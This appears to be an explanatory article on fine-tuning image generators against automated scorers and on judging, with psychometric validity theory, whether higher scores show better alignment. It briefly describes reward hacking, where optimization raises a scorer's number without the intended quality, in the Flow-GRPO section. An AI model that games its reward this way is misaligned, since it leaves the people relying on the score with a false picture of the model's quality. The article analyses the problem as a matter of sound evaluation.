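# Automated scorers as evidence that fine-tuning improved a generative model's alignment

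## How image generators are fine-tuned and scored

A text-to-image generator, such as Stable Diffusion, FLUX or DALL-E, produces a picture from a written description called the prompt. Developers first train the generator on a very large collection of captioned images, mostly from the internet. The resulting base model can draw almost anything, but it makes characteristic mistakes. *ImageReward* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) lists wrong numbers and attributes of objects, distorted or duplicated limbs, and styles that most people do not like. Developers therefore often fine-tune the base model, which means training it a little further on a narrower aim. This aim is usually called "alignment", which in this field means that images follow the prompt more closely, that people like them more, or some mixture of the two.

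Asking people to compare thousands of images is slow and expensive, so developers usually measure the effect of fine-tuning with a scorer. A scorer is an automated procedure that either assigns a number to a prompt and an image or picks one of two images. A typical paper reports that the fine-tuned model's images score higher than the base model's. The strength of that result as evidence of better alignment depends on what the scorer computes and how fine-tuning changed the generator to raise the score.

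### From noise to image

Most of the generators discussed here are diffusion models. To train one, developers mix a known amount of random noise into an image and have a neural network predict the noise from the mixture and the caption. The training loss is the squared difference between the predicted noise and the actual noise. To generate an image, the program starts from pure noise, has the network estimate the noise, removes part of it, and repeats. Clark, Vicol and colleagues (2023), in *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards*, used 50 such steps with Stable Diffusion 1.4. In that generator, the steps work on a compressed representation of the image, and a separate decoder turns the final result into pixels. The random seed fixes the starting noise, so the same prompt gives a different picture with each seed.

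Newer generators such as Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX use a variant called flow matching. The noisy image lies on a straight line between a real image and pure noise, and the network learns the direction of travel along that line. Once the seed is fixed, generation involves no further randomness, which matters for one of the fine-tuning methods below. The two designs are otherwise similar, and what follows applies to both unless noted.

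A network trained like this tends to follow its prompt only loosely. The standard remedy comes from Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*. During training they blank out the conditioning information (here, the caption) at random some of the time, so that one network learns to predict noise both with a prompt and without one. At generation time the program makes both predictions at every step and exaggerates the difference between them:

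prediction used = (prediction without prompt) + w × (prediction with prompt − prediction without prompt)

The number w is the guidance scale. Suppose that at some point in the image the network predicts 0.20 without the prompt and 0.30 with it. At w = 1, the program uses 0.30, the prediction with the prompt. At w = 7.5, a typical setting, it uses 0.20 + 7.5 × 0.10 = 0.95. Ho and Salimans write the rule slightly differently, so their w is smaller by one for the same effect. Raising the guidance scale makes each image more typical of its prompt, and the images for one prompt become more alike.

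The earlier technique steered generation with the gradient of an image classifier, and researchers then judged the output with measures also built on image classifiers. Ho and Salimans asked whether the technique did well on those measures simply because it was fooling classifiers, so they wanted a method that didn't use one. Their method produced a similar trade-off between quality and variety.

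The guidance scale is a setting that doesn't change the model's weights. Users can adjust it for both the base model and the fine-tuned model, so a comparison of the two has to include the value used for each.

### Following the gradient of a reward

Fine-tuning needs a signal that distinguishes better images from worse ones. Very often that signal is a scorer, which is called a reward when used this way.

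When a scorer is a neural network, as many are, a computer can calculate how a tiny change in each pixel would change the score. It can then trace this effect back through the decoder and the denoising steps to the generator's weights, and adjust each weight slightly in the direction that raises the score. Memory is the obstacle, because the calculation has to keep track of every step.

Reward Feedback Learning (ReFL), which Xu and colleagues introduced together with their scorer ImageReward, gets round this by using a single step. The program denoises from pure noise without recording anything, stops at a random point between steps 30 and 40 of 40, predicts the finished image from there, scores the prediction, and sends the gradient back through that one step. Xu and colleagues chose this range because, when they scored half-finished images, every image scored badly up to step 15, and the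 scores separated good images from bad ones only after about step 30. They also mix in the original training loss to keep the generator from overfitting.

Clark and colleagues instead score the finished image. Their method, DRaFT, can carry the gradient back through the entire chain of steps, and it saves memory by training only a small set of added weights while the original ones stay frozen. Because the added weights are separate, users can also scale them to choose any point between the base model and the fully fine-tuned one. Clark and colleagues found that going back through the full chain can make gradients explode, and that going back through the last step alone was the most efficient use of computation. Xu and colleagues had reported that training on the last step alone was very unstable and gave bad results. The two set-ups differ in several respects, and neither paper establishes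 which difference explains the conflicting results.

Gradient methods are fast. On a test with 45 animal names as prompts, DRaFT raised an aesthetic predictor's score more than 200 times faster than the reinforcement-learning method described next. However, gradient methods need a differentiable reward, which rules out, for instance, a program that counts objects.

### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the reward can be a black box. A scorer rates the generator's images, and training makes high-scoring images more probable. This is difficult for diffusion models because nobody can practically compute the probability that one produces a given finished image. Black, Janner and colleagues (2023), in *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, solved this by treating each denoising step as a separate decision. Each step produces a slightly cleaner image from the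 prompt, the step number and the current noisy image. The possible results of a step follow a simple bell curve, so their probabilities are easy to compute. Only the finished image is scored, and the update raises the probability of all the steps that led to a high-scoring image. Their method, denoising diffusion policy optimization (DDPO), needs only the reward's value. One of the rewards in their experiments was the size of the image as a JPEG file.

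Black and colleagues trained on at most 398 prompts at once. Two methods from May 2025 work at a larger scale, and both adapt Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm from language-model training. These are Flow-GRPO, by Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Flow-GRPO*, and DanceGRPO, by Xue, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *DanceGRPO*, who always trained on more than 10,000 prompts. For each prompt the generator makes a group of images, and the algorithm converts each reward into a standing within its group:

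advantage = (reward − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

If four images for one prompt score 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, the mean is 0.5, the standard deviation is about 0.22, and the advantages are roughly −1.3, −0.4, +0.4 and +1.3. Training then makes the last two images more likely and the first two less likely. Scores of 0.52, 0.54, 0.56 and 0.58 would produce the same advantages. Differences that a person could not see therefore affect training as much as large ones, provided that the scorer ranks them consistently.

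GRPO needs a varied group of outputs to compare, but a flow-matching generator follows a fixed path from its starting noise. Both teams therefore add a little randomness to each generation step. Liu and colleagues prove that their version leaves the overall distribution of noisy images unchanged at every step. They also cut the number of steps during training from 40 to 10, which made training more than four times faster without lowering the final reward. They subtract a penalty from the reward for moving far from the base model, and regard it as necessary to prevent reward hacking, where the training score rises but the quality it is meant to measure does not. Xue and colleagues saw little difference without the penalty and leave it out by default. The survey *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (2026) reports rapid growth in research on Flow-GRPO since mid-2025, with extensions to video,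 3D objects and speech.

### Training directly on preference pairs

The remaining approach uses no scorer during training. It starts from a dataset in which people chose between two images for the same prompt. The most common such dataset is Pick-a-Pic, whose second version has about 900,000 pairs for 58,000 prompts. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which also comes from work on language models, trains the generator to make the chosen images more probable and the rejected ones less probable, relative to the base model. The textbook *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) gives the reasons for avoiding reinforcement learning: it is unstable and computationally demanding, needs fresh samples for every update, and optimizes a stand-in for human preference whose flaws the training can exploit.

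Bram Wallace and colleagues adapted DPO to diffusion models under the name Diffusion-DPO. Again the probability of a finished image is out of reach, and the derivation, which the survey *Alignment of Diffusion Models* (2024) sets out, replaces it with something computable. It bounds the loss over the whole denoising path by a loss at one randomly chosen step, and then gets the noisy image for that step by adding noise to the finished one. What remains is a comparison of denoising errors. For each image in the pair, let d be the fine-tuned model's squared error in predicting the noise minus the base model's error on the same noisy image. Then

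loss = −log σ(−k × (d for the chosen image − d for the rejected image))

where σ(z) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−z) squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and k is a positive constant. Before training both values of d are zero and the loss is log 2, about 0.69. Suppose that after some training d is −0.01 for the chosen image and +0.01 for the rejected one. With k = 100 the loss is then −log σ(2), about 0.13. Only the difference between the two values counts. The loss also falls if the model gets worse at denoising both images, so long as it gets worse faster on the rejected one.

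Jiang, Wen and Liu (2026), in *Rethinking Preference Alignment for Diffusion Models with Classifier-Free Guidance*, tested Diffusion-DPO on a toy problem using points from eight clusters, four of which were marked as preferred. The trained model drifted from the ideal answer and collapsed if training ran too long. To address this, they adapted the guidance formula so that each step starts with the base model's prediction and adds w times the difference between the preference-tuned model's prediction and the base model's. Changing w adjusts the strength of the preference at generation time, much like changing the guidance scale.

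Xue and colleagues compared all of these approaches by using each to train Stable Diffusion 1.4 to score higher on HPS-v2.1. The base model scored 0.239, DPO 0.241, DDPO 0.297, ReFL 0.357 and DanceGRPO, their own method, 0.365. They ran the competing methods themselves and measured the results with the same scorer that supplied the training signal. The ranking shows how much each method can raise the HPS-v2.1 score, but showing that the images improved in the same order would require other evidence.

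### Scores from CLIP

The oldest scorer still in general use is CLIPScore. CLIP is a model that OpenAI trained on 400 million images with captions from the web. It turns an image into a list of numbers, a vector, and a text into another vector of the same length, and its training pulls the vectors of matching images and captions together. Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues (2021), in *CLIPScore*, proposed to measure how well a caption fits an image by the angle between the two:

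CLIPScore = 2.5 × max(cos(c, v), 0)

The cosine between the text's vector, c, and the image's vector, v, is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. The real vectors have 512 entries, but this example uses three, with c = (1, 2, 2) and v = (−3, 4, 0). Multiplying matching entries and adding the results gives a dot product of −3 + 8 + 0 = 5. The lengths are 3 and 5, so the cosine is 5 ÷ 15 = 0.33. CLIPScore multiplies a positive cosine by 2.5, which gives 0.83.

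Hessel and colleagues multiplied the cosine by 2.5 for convenience. They never saw a negative cosine and generally saw values between zero and about 0.4, so they stretched that range to fill the scale from 0 to 1. They built the score to judge captions written for a given image. People who evaluate generators use it to judge images made from a given prompt, and they often leave out the factor. Xu and colleagues report an average CLIP score of 0.276 for Stable Diffusion 1.4, and Xue and colleagues report 0.363 for the same generator. Both appear to be plain cosines. The prompts were different, and the version of CLIP may have been too. The gap between the two figures is larger than most gains that papers claim for fine-tuning, so a CLIP score from one paper can't serve as a baseline for another.

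The LAION aesthetic predictor is a simpler scorer that also uses CLIP. It is a linear model that takes CLIP's vector for an image and predicts how people would rate the image from 1 to 10. It was trained on 176,000 human ratings, and according to Black and colleagues, the highest-rated images were mostly artwork. The predictor never receives the prompt, so a painting of a castle gets the same score whether the prompt was "a castle" or "two dogs on a beach".

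### Learned reward models

A learned reward model is a scorer trained on people's choices between images. Nearly all of them rest on the Bradley–Terry model, a formula that links scores to choices. If two images for the same prompt have scores r₁ and r₂, then

probability that people prefer image 1 = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

If two images have equal scores, the predicted chance that a person prefers either one is 50%. A lead of one point raises the higher-scoring image's chance to 73%, and a lead of two points raises it to 88%. Developers train the scorer on pairs of images by adjusting its weights so that it assigns high probabilities to the choices people made. For ImageReward, annotators ranked four to nine images per prompt, and a ranking of nine images yields up to 36 pairs. Xu and colleagues gathered 136,892 pairs for 8,878 prompts.

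*Divergence Minimization Preference Optimization for Diffusion Model Alignment* (2025) reports mean ImageReward scores on the Pick-a-Pic v2 prompts of 0.5111 for the base model, Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL), and 0.7584 for the same model after Diffusion-DPO. The difference is 0.2473. Since e^−0.2473 is 0.781, the formula gives 1 ÷ 1.781, or 56%. The gain is almost half of the starting score, yet it corresponds to a predicted preference of 56 to 44 for the fine-tuned model. This figure is rough, because the formula applies to single pairs of images and the inputs here are averages, but it shows the size of the gain better than the raw scores do.

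The formula uses only differences between scores, so adding 10 to every score would change no prediction, and the zero point has no meaning. The formula also works only on the scale on which the scorer learned. For PickScore, the reward model trained on the Pick-a-Pic choices, the paper just named reports 0.2203 for SDXL, while Flow-GRPO reports 22.34 for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, evidently on the same scale multiplied by 100. In the table with the SDXL score, Diffusion-DPO raises PickScore by 0.0053. The formula converts that gain to a preference of 50.1% as printed, or 63% if it is first multiplied by 100.

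The reward models in common use differ mainly in their base network and in whose choices they were trained on. ImageReward builds on BLIP, an image-and-text model similar in purpose to CLIP. PickScore and HPSv2 are retrained versions of CLIP, and HPSv2 was trained on about 798,000 choices. The newest, *HPSv3* (Ma, Shui and colleagues, 2025), builds on the much larger vision-language model Qwen2-VL and was trained on 1.17 million comparisons, which include real photographs as well as generated images. It produces a mean and a spread for each image instead of a single score, and averages the Bradley–Terry probability over the spreads of the two images being compared. When the spreads are wide, the prediction moves toward 50%, which suits pairs on which annotators disagree.

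### Detectors, questions and judges

Some scorers check the content of the image piece by piece. GenEval, a 2023 benchmark by Dhruba Ghosh and colleagues, uses prompts from fixed templates, such as "a photo of a bench left of a bear". An object detector draws boxes around objects in the image, the program identifies their colours and infers their positions from the boxes, and a set of rules determines whether the image fits the prompt. The score is the share of images that pass, over six kinds of task that include counting, colours and positions. For use as a training reward, Liu and colleagues gave partial credit for counting. If the prompt specifies four giraffes and the detector finds three, the reward is 1 − 1/4 = 0.75. They also gave partial credit for written text, based on how many characters would have to change for the text in the image to match the text in the prompt.

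Question-answering scorers are more flexible than detectors, which handle only the objects and relations their designers foresaw. In TIFA, a language model turns the prompt into a list of questions with known answers, a second model answers them by looking at the image, and the score is the share of answers that match. For "a red dog on a blue sofa", the questions might be whether there is a dog, what colour it is, whether there is a sofa, and what colour that is. Three correct answers would give a score of 0.75. DSG (Davidsonian Scene Graph) adds dependencies between the questions, so that an image without a dog gets no credit for the dog's colour. VQAScore is the probability that a model answers "yes" when asked whether the image shows the text of the prompt. In 2023, Black and colleagues had the vision-language model LLaVA describe the image, and rewarded the generator for the similarity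 between this description and the prompt.

The most general scorer is a multimodal judge, a general-purpose model that reads both text and images. The evaluator gives it the prompt, one or two generated images and written instructions, and it returns a rating or a choice. The result depends on the model and the wording of the instructions rather than on a fixed formula, so two studies that use the same model with different instructions may be measuring different things.

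### The two senses of alignment

Prompt consistency is how closely an image matches its prompt. Human preference is which image people choose when shown two or more for the same prompt. Hartwig, Engel and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Quality Metrics for Text-to-Image Generation*, make a similar distinction between "compositional quality", which depends on the prompt, and "general image quality", which does not. They note that a high value of one does not guarantee a high value of the other, and advise evaluators to report both. Human preference differs from general image quality, however, because people choosing between images usually know the prompt and take some account of it.

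| Scorer | Uses the prompt? | What the number is | Sense of alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPScore | Yes | Rescaled cosine between text and image vectors | Prompt consistency |
| ImageReward, PickScore, HPSv2, HPSv3 | Yes | Predicted strength of preference | Human preference, with prompt consistency mixed in |
| LAION aesthetic predictor | No | Predicted rating from 1 to 10 | The part of human preference that concerns looks |
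| GenEval | Yes, from templates | Share of images that pass a rule | Prompt consistency |
| TIFA, DSG, VQAScore | Yes | Share of right answers, or probability of "yes" | Prompt consistency |
| Multimodal judge | Yes | Rating or choice | Whichever the instructions ask for |

Scorers labelled "human preference" are based on choices made by different groups of people under different instructions, which affects how much prompt consistency counts in the score. ImageReward's annotators rated each image for agreement with the prompt, fidelity and harmlessness before ranking the images. HPSv3's annotators chose by aesthetics, similarity to the prompt and overall coherence, with no fixed standard for weighing these criteria. For *Pick-a-Pic* (2023), ordinary users wrote their own prompts and chose between the results. These users knew what their prompts were meant to produce, whereas hired annotators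 have to guess.

Fine-tuning can improve a model's alignment as measured by preference scorers while worsening it as measured by prompt consistency. When Xue and colleagues trained FLUX on the preference scorer HPS-v2.1 alone, that score rose from 0.304 to 0.372. PickScore, a preference scorer that was not used in training, rose from 0.224 to 0.230. But both measures of prompt consistency fell, the CLIP score from 0.405 to 0.376 and GenEval accuracy from 66% to 56%. Adding the CLIP score to the reward brought GenEval accuracy up to 69%, with a smaller gain on HPS-v2.1. The conflict is not inevitable, since training Stable Diffusion 1.4 on HPS-v2.1 alone raised all four scores. Readers therefore can't tell from the word "alignment" in a paper's title whether both kinds of score improved.

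### How papers report success

Reports of fine-tuning usually present results in a table of mean scores or win rates, with one row per model and one column per scorer. A win rate here is the share of prompts on which the scorer rates the fine-tuned model's image above the base model's. In a typical example, Jiang and colleagues use six scorers (PickScore, HPSv2, HPSv3, ImageReward, CLIP score and the aesthetic predictor) on sets of test prompts that include 424 from Pick-a-Pic and 1,632 from Parti-Prompts. Their main measure is the win rate, because they consider it more robust than the raw scores. The base model's win rate is 50.0 in every column by definition.

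*Rethinking Direct Preference Optimization in Diffusion Models* (2025) reports win rates for Diffusion-DPO against SDXL of between 50.9% and 73.3% on five scorers, with an average of 65.1%. The win rate measures how often a scorer gives the fine-tuned model's image a higher score, but not how much higher. The average also combines results from scorers that measure different senses of alignment.

Means keep the size of the difference, on scales that few readers can interpret. These are the figures for the Pick-a-Pic v2 prompts from the table that supplied the worked example above, where DMPO is the new method that the paper proposes:

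| Scorer | SDXL (base model) | With Diffusion-DPO | With DMPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| PickScore | 0.2203 | 0.2256 | 0.2264 |
| HPS | 0.2661 | 0.2709 | 0.2730 |
| CLIP | 0.3609 | 0.3722 | 0.3741 |
| Aesthetic | 5.9892 | 5.9890 | 5.9422 |
| ImageReward | 0.5111 | 0.7584 | 0.8563 |

The new method, DMPO, leads on four scorers but scores below the base model on the aesthetic predictor. The paper also reports a user study in which people preferred DMPO to the other methods on each of three questions. The overlap between training and evaluation is also typical. Jiang and colleagues, for example, fine-tune mainly on Pick-a-Pic pairs, and PickScore was trained on Pick-a-Pic choices, so a generator can raise its PickScore by learning the preferences of the same group of users.

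Papers that train with reinforcement learning often separate the score they trained on from held-out scorers, which were not used in training. Liu and colleagues report that Flow-GRPO raised the GenEval accuracy of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium from 63% to 95%. On a different set of prompts, ImageReward rose from 0.87 to 1.03 and the aesthetic score fell from 5.39 to 5.25. They take such figures as a sign that image quality did not decline.

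Papers also report gains as percentages, which need the most care to interpret. The DanceGRPO abstract reports improvements of "up to 181%". That figure comes from a learned score for video motion quality, which rose from 1.37 to 3.85. If a score has an arbitrary zero, as Bradley–Terry scores do, the size of any percentage gain is arbitrary too. Adding 10 to both numbers would make the same improvement 22%.

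## Stating what a higher score is supposed to show

A win rate or mean score describes how a scorer rated one set of images. "Fine-tuning improved alignment" is a claim about the generator, and it needs more support than the number alone. Psychometricians, who measure abilities, attitudes and personality, have long worked on the same problem. A tester sees only a pupil's answers and has to justify inferring the pupil's intelligence from them.

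In an invented example, a developer fine-tunes an image generator, then makes one image with the base model and one with the fine-tuned model for each of 500 prompts. A scorer rates the fine-tuned model's image higher on 350 of the prompts, a win rate of 70%. The developer announces that fine-tuning has improved the generator's alignment.

The developer's announcement of the 70% figure could be a claim about prompt consistency or human preference. It could also mean only that this scorer rates the fine-tuned model's outputs higher, which is true but matters little to anyone who isn't studying the scorer. The figure is the same in each case, but each claim needs different evidence.

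### Validity belongs to an interpretation

Psychologists used to judge a test mainly by its correlation with a criterion, a separate measure of whatever the tester wanted to predict. An employer can judge a test of handling blocks this way, since only performance on the job matters. Tests of anxiety and intelligence are harder to judge, because every available criterion is open to dispute. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) covers these cases. It defines a construct as an attribute that testers assume the scores reflect.

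Cronbach and Meehl imagine a test whose scores correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed an exam. To support a prediction about sweating, researchers need only report the correlation and describe the study. If they also claim that the test measures proneness to anxiety, rival explanations become relevant. For example, the test might measure academic ambition, in which case a threat to the students' money should give a different result. A correlation with other people's ratings of the students' tenseness would support the anxiety interpretation, and negligible correlations with social class and career aims would count against the ambition one. Cronbach and Meehl conclude that researchers can validate only a principle for making inferences from a test, not the test itself.

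The same goes for the invented 70%. As a fact about the scorer, it needs only a description of the models, prompts and settings, but the inference from the scorer's choices to people's choices needs validating.

This view is now official in American testing. The American Educational Research Association, the American Psychological Association and the National Council on Measurement in Education jointly publish the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*. The 2014 edition, available through their *Open Access files*, defines validity as the degree to which evidence and theory support an interpretation of scores for a proposed use. It rejects the unqualified phrase "the validity of the test". Anyone who proposes a new use has to supply evidence for it. Hessel and colleagues built CLIPScore to evaluate captions, so developers who use it to compare two generators can't rely on its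 record with captions alone.

The Standards illustrate the point with a school district that tests children's readiness for kindergarten and turns away those with low scores. High scores may well predict success in kindergarten. But to claim that this policy does the most good for children, the district needs other evidence, because the low scorers might gain the most from attending. Similarly, a scorer might be good enough to pick the best of four images for a user but not to evaluate a generator trained to raise the scores it gives.

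Some theorists disagree and treat validity as a property of the test itself. In their view, a test is valid if the attribute it is meant to measure exists and differences in that attribute cause differences in the scores. This idea is simpler but awkward for scorers of generated images. Fine-tuning changes which images the scorer receives, and can change what makes their scores differ, even though the scorer itself is unchanged.

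Messick's *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995) combines the older types of validity into one overall judgment about what scores mean and what follows from using them. This leaves open which evidence to collect. Kane's *An Argument-based Approach to Validation* (1990) observes that the literature gave more guidance on how to gather evidence than on which kinds a particular case needs. Kane proposes choosing the evidence based on the interpretation, by writing down the claims it depends on and then evaluating each one.

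### From psychology to machine learning

Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, brought these ideas to computer science. They argue that many harms from automated decisions come from confusing a construct with its operationalization, the procedure used to measure it. One of their examples is software that American healthcare providers use to choose patients for extra care. The software is meant to find the patients with the greatest needs, but many of the programs predict future costs instead. Black and white patients with similar needs had very different past costs, partly because they had different access to care. In one such program, only 18% of the selected patients were Black. Developers make a similar substitution with a learned reward model. The model predicts the choices of particular annotators working under particular instructions, and developers treat those choices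 as human preference in general.

Jacobs and Wallach also explain why more data can't repair a poor substitute. They write each measurement of a person's height as

measurement = true height + error

With an unbiased ruler, the errors are sometimes positive and sometimes negative, so the average of many measurements approaches the true height. On dating sites, men and women both exaggerate their heights, men more often and by more, so averaging more profiles doesn't remove the exaggeration. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, a 2025 paper on language models as judges, connects random errors, like the ruler's, to reliability and systematic errors, like the exaggerated heights, to validity. This distinction is a reason to be careful with large prompt sets. In the invented example, 50,000 prompts would make the 70% more precise but would not remove any systematic bias in the scorer.

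Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, extend the approach to generative AI and separate four levels of measurement. Applied to prompt consistency, the levels might look like this:

| Level | Example for prompt consistency |
|---|---|
| Background concept | Everything people might mean by an image "following" its prompt |
| Systematized concept | The share of the objects, counts, colours and positions in the prompt that the image shows correctly |
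| Measurement instrument | One model that writes questions from the prompt, another that answers them from the image, and a rule for adding up the answers |
| Measurement | 0.75 for a particular image |

Separating the definition from the instrument makes it clearer what a disagreement is about. If two evaluators disagree over whether an unrequested dog should count against an image, they disagree about the definition, which better software won't settle. Wallach and colleagues complain that machine-learning researchers often jump straight from the background concept to the instrument. The well-known stereotype benchmarks StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs left crowdworkers to rely on their own ideas of what a stereotype is, which may conflict, for example over whether a true generalization counts. Annotators asked to choose the "better" of two images, with no further definition, face the same difficulty.

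### Evidence for and against an interpretation

Content evidence concerns whether a test covers the construct it is meant to measure. A higher GenEval score can support a claim about counting, colours and positions, but offers little support for one about matching the mood or artistic style in a prompt. Messick calls such a gap construct underrepresentation. The LAION aesthetic predictor has the same problem if a developer uses it to measure human preference, because it ignores the prompt.

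Criterion evidence compares a score with a separate measure of the outcome of interest. For scorers, this is usually the agreement rate, the share of image pairs on which the scorer picks the image that people picked. Wallach and colleagues argue that checking an instrument against labelled data covers a single, very narrow definition of validity. The labels also need checking, because hired annotators may misjudge what the prompt's writer wanted, and a scorer that agrees with them will repeat the mistake.

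People can come to trust a test more than the criterion first used to validate it. Cronbach and Meehl give the example of the thermometer, which people first trusted because it roughly agreed with what felt hot. It then proved more consistent than touch and fitted better into physical theory, so it replaced touch as the standard. A scorer of prompt consistency could likewise replace human annotation as the standard, since a good detector may count twelve birds more accurately than a hurried annotator. A scorer of human preference probably could not, because what people choose is the construct itself, even though one person's choice is only a noisy sample of it.

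Convergent evidence is agreement between different measures of the same construct, and discriminant evidence is a suitably weak relationship with measures of other things. Campbell and Fiske (1959) introduced both terms in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*. They treat every test as a combination of a trait and a method, and advise researchers to measure several traits by several methods. In one of their datasets, the method influenced the scores far more than the trait did. Schoolchildren's ratings of each other's courtesy correlated 0.74 with their ratings of each other's honesty, but only 0.13 with courtesy as measured by a word-association test.

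An evaluator could run the same check on images by measuring prompt consistency and visual appeal, each with both a CLIP-based scorer and human ratings. If the two CLIP-based scores correlate more strongly with each other than either does with human ratings of the same quality, they mostly reflect CLIP. Another discriminant check is to make an image prettier without changing what it shows. The prompt-consistency score should hardly change.

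Campbell and Fiske place reliability and validity on one scale, with reliability as agreement between the most similar methods and validity as agreement between the most different ones. PickScore and HPSv2 are both retrained versions of CLIP, so their agreement is toward the reliability end, while agreement between PickScore and fresh human choices is closer to validity. Jacobs and Wallach warn that agreement with measures that nobody has properly validated can give "a false sense of security". For example, two programs that both use arrests as a proxy for crime will agree whether or not arrests are a good proxy.

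Evaluators of language models have begun to use the same standards. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) applies them to benchmarks for abstract abilities such as reasoning, and requires results to correlate "with, and only with, tests for similar phenomena". *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) uses mathematical reasoning as an example. If MATH, FrontierMath and AIME 2024 all measure it, a model's scores on them should converge to some degree, and the pattern of correlations should distinguish this ability from others.

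Construct-irrelevant variance is systematic variation in scores caused by something other than the construct. In Messick's terms, it can make a test too hard, as when a science exam demands advanced reading skills, or too easy, as when some pupils already know the passage in a reading test. Cronbach and Meehl show how to put a lower limit on it. If creativity is defined as independent of knowledge, and a creativity test correlates 0.40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge, then at least 0.40², or 16%, of the creativity test's reliable variance has nothing to do with creativity. If the creativity test also correlates 0.60 with a task that does require creativity, they tentatively put the share due to creativity between 36% and 84%. The same arithmetic would apply to a prompt-consistency score that correlated 0.40 with how colourful the images were, provided that colourful images didn't actually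 follow their prompts any better. In *What makes a good metric?*, Ross, Hall and colleagues (2024) looked for such influences in four prompt-consistency scorers, none of which met all the requirements they set.

Whether an image feature is irrelevant depends on the construct the scorer is meant to measure. Bright colours are irrelevant to whether an image shows two dogs, but if people like bright colours, a preference scorer should reward them as much as people do.

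Measurement invariance means that a score has the same relationship to the construct in every group. Two equally anxious people should have the same expected score on an anxiety test, whatever their sex or first language. For generators the groups are the base model and the fine-tuned model:

average score at a given quality, base model = average score at that quality, fine-tuned model

Suppose people would like the two models' images equally, and the differences between their scores across prompts follow a bell curve centered on zero with a standard deviation of 1 point. If the scorer then adds a constant 0.52 points to the fine-tuned model's images, perhaps for a glossy finish that people neither like nor dislike, that model wins on 70% of prompts. The scorer could still rank images within each model quite well, so a test on images from the base model alone would miss the problem.

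Fine-tuning a model on a scorer is a form of coaching. Cronbach and Meehl cite the psychometrician Harold Gulliksen's point that if coaching raises pupils' test scores and also improves their schoolwork, the rise supports the test as a measure of intellectual functioning, but if it raises only the scores, the test is a poor measure. For image generators, people's choices between the images take the place of schoolwork.

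### From 70% to better alignment

Under Kane's method, the developer in the invented example must write out the four steps between 350 wins and the conclusion: from these samples to all samples, from the score to the construct, from a difference to an effect of fine-tuning, and from test prompts to real use.

**From these samples to all samples.** The developer has one image per model for each prompt, and other seeds or prompts would have given different results. If the 500 prompts are independent random draws, the 95% confidence interval for the win rate runs from about 66% to 74%, but this doesn't specify the population they were drawn from. Wallach and colleagues ask evaluators to name that population and explain how they sampled from it. Fifty subjects with ten near-identical prompts each would provide much less information than 500 unrelated prompts. The inference fails if new prompts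 from the same source, with new seeds, give a win rate of about 50%.

The developer assumes that people would broadly agree with the scorer about which model is better. The developer can test this directly by showing people the same 500 pairs. If people choose the fine-tuned model's image about half the time or less, in a study large and careful enough to detect a real preference, that would refute the assumption. Indirect evidence can weaken the assumption without refuting it. Suppose that raising the colour saturation of the base model's images improves their scores just as often. Saturation could then explain the 70% result, but people might like the extra saturation too.

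Even if people do prefer the fine-tuned model's images, the reason might be unrelated to the training. The developer may have used a higher guidance scale for that model, more denoising steps, or a program that expands short prompts. If the advantage disappears once both models use the same settings, fine-tuning didn't cause it. Even with matched settings, the base model might do as well at a different guidance scale, in which case a user could get the same improvement by changing that setting. Researchers can also train the base model on the same images without the preference labels. If this produces the same gain, the improvement came from the training images rather than the preferences.

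Real users may write longer prompts than the test prompts or use other languages. They may also make several images and keep one, which a test with one image per prompt doesn't measure. A fine-tuned model that draws almost the same picture every time could win most of the one-to-one comparisons and still serve these users worse, because they would have less to choose from. The developer's claim fails for real use if people who use both models for their own work see no improvement.

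The conclusion needs all four steps. A reader who thinks each has a 90% chance of holding, and treats them as independent, should give the whole argument about a 66% chance (0.9⁴). The Standards likewise state that strong evidence for one part of an interpretation doesn't reduce the need for evidence on the others. Adding prompts helps only with the first step. A developer who can't support the later steps can still make a smaller claim, such as that this scorer gives the new model higher scores on prompts of this kind.

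Cronbach and Meehl write that when a prediction fails, any link in the chain may be wrong. If people have no preference between the two models, the scorer may be at fault, but the annotators may also have rushed or viewed the images too small. Cronbach and Meehl let the investigator blame the study only if he or she can point to a specific fault in it. The investigator should then run an adequate study before publishing anything.

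### Whether standards for tests of people apply

Cronbach and Meehl define a construct as "some postulated attribute of people". Psychologists also have theories about how people answer questions, and data from large numbers of test takers who differ from one another. The invented example has only two test takers, a generator and a modified copy of it. Fine-tuning can also adjust a generator directly until its score rises, which no one does to human test takers. These differences give some reason to doubt that psychometric standards carry over to image generators.

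Because a scorer rates images, an evaluator can check how its scores relate to people's judgments over thousands of pictures without any theory of what goes on inside the generator. Messick explicitly allows scores to describe objects as well as people, and gives the "quality of artistic products" as an example. Human preference is itself a fact about people. Wallach and colleagues add that the concepts measured in evaluations of generative AI are abstract, often contested and tied to society, much like the ideology or media bias that social scientists measure. They recommend borrowing the process of measurement, but concede that nobody should simply give a human competency test to a model.

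Psychologists often fall short of these standards. Schimmack argues in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that the construct validity of many popular psychological measures is unknown, because few researchers carry out the programme that Cronbach and Meehl described. Developers therefore can't make a scorer credible just by describing it in psychology's terms.

The small number of models is still a problem. A scorer can agree with people on most pairs of images and still rank two generators wrongly if its mistakes consistently favour one of them. A high agreement rate on images from older generators does not rule this out, so people need to judge images from the two models being compared.

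## Checking that the gain is larger than the noise

If the developer in the invented example repeated the whole exercise, the 70% win rate would change. Using more prompts would average out only some of the sources of this variation.

| What could differ | Example | Do more prompts help? |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Another 500 prompts from the same source | Yes |
| Random seeds | Another image from each model for each prompt | Yes |
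| Training run | The same fine-tuning with another seed | No |
| Scorer version and image preprocessing | Another release of CLIP, or a different way of resizing images | No |
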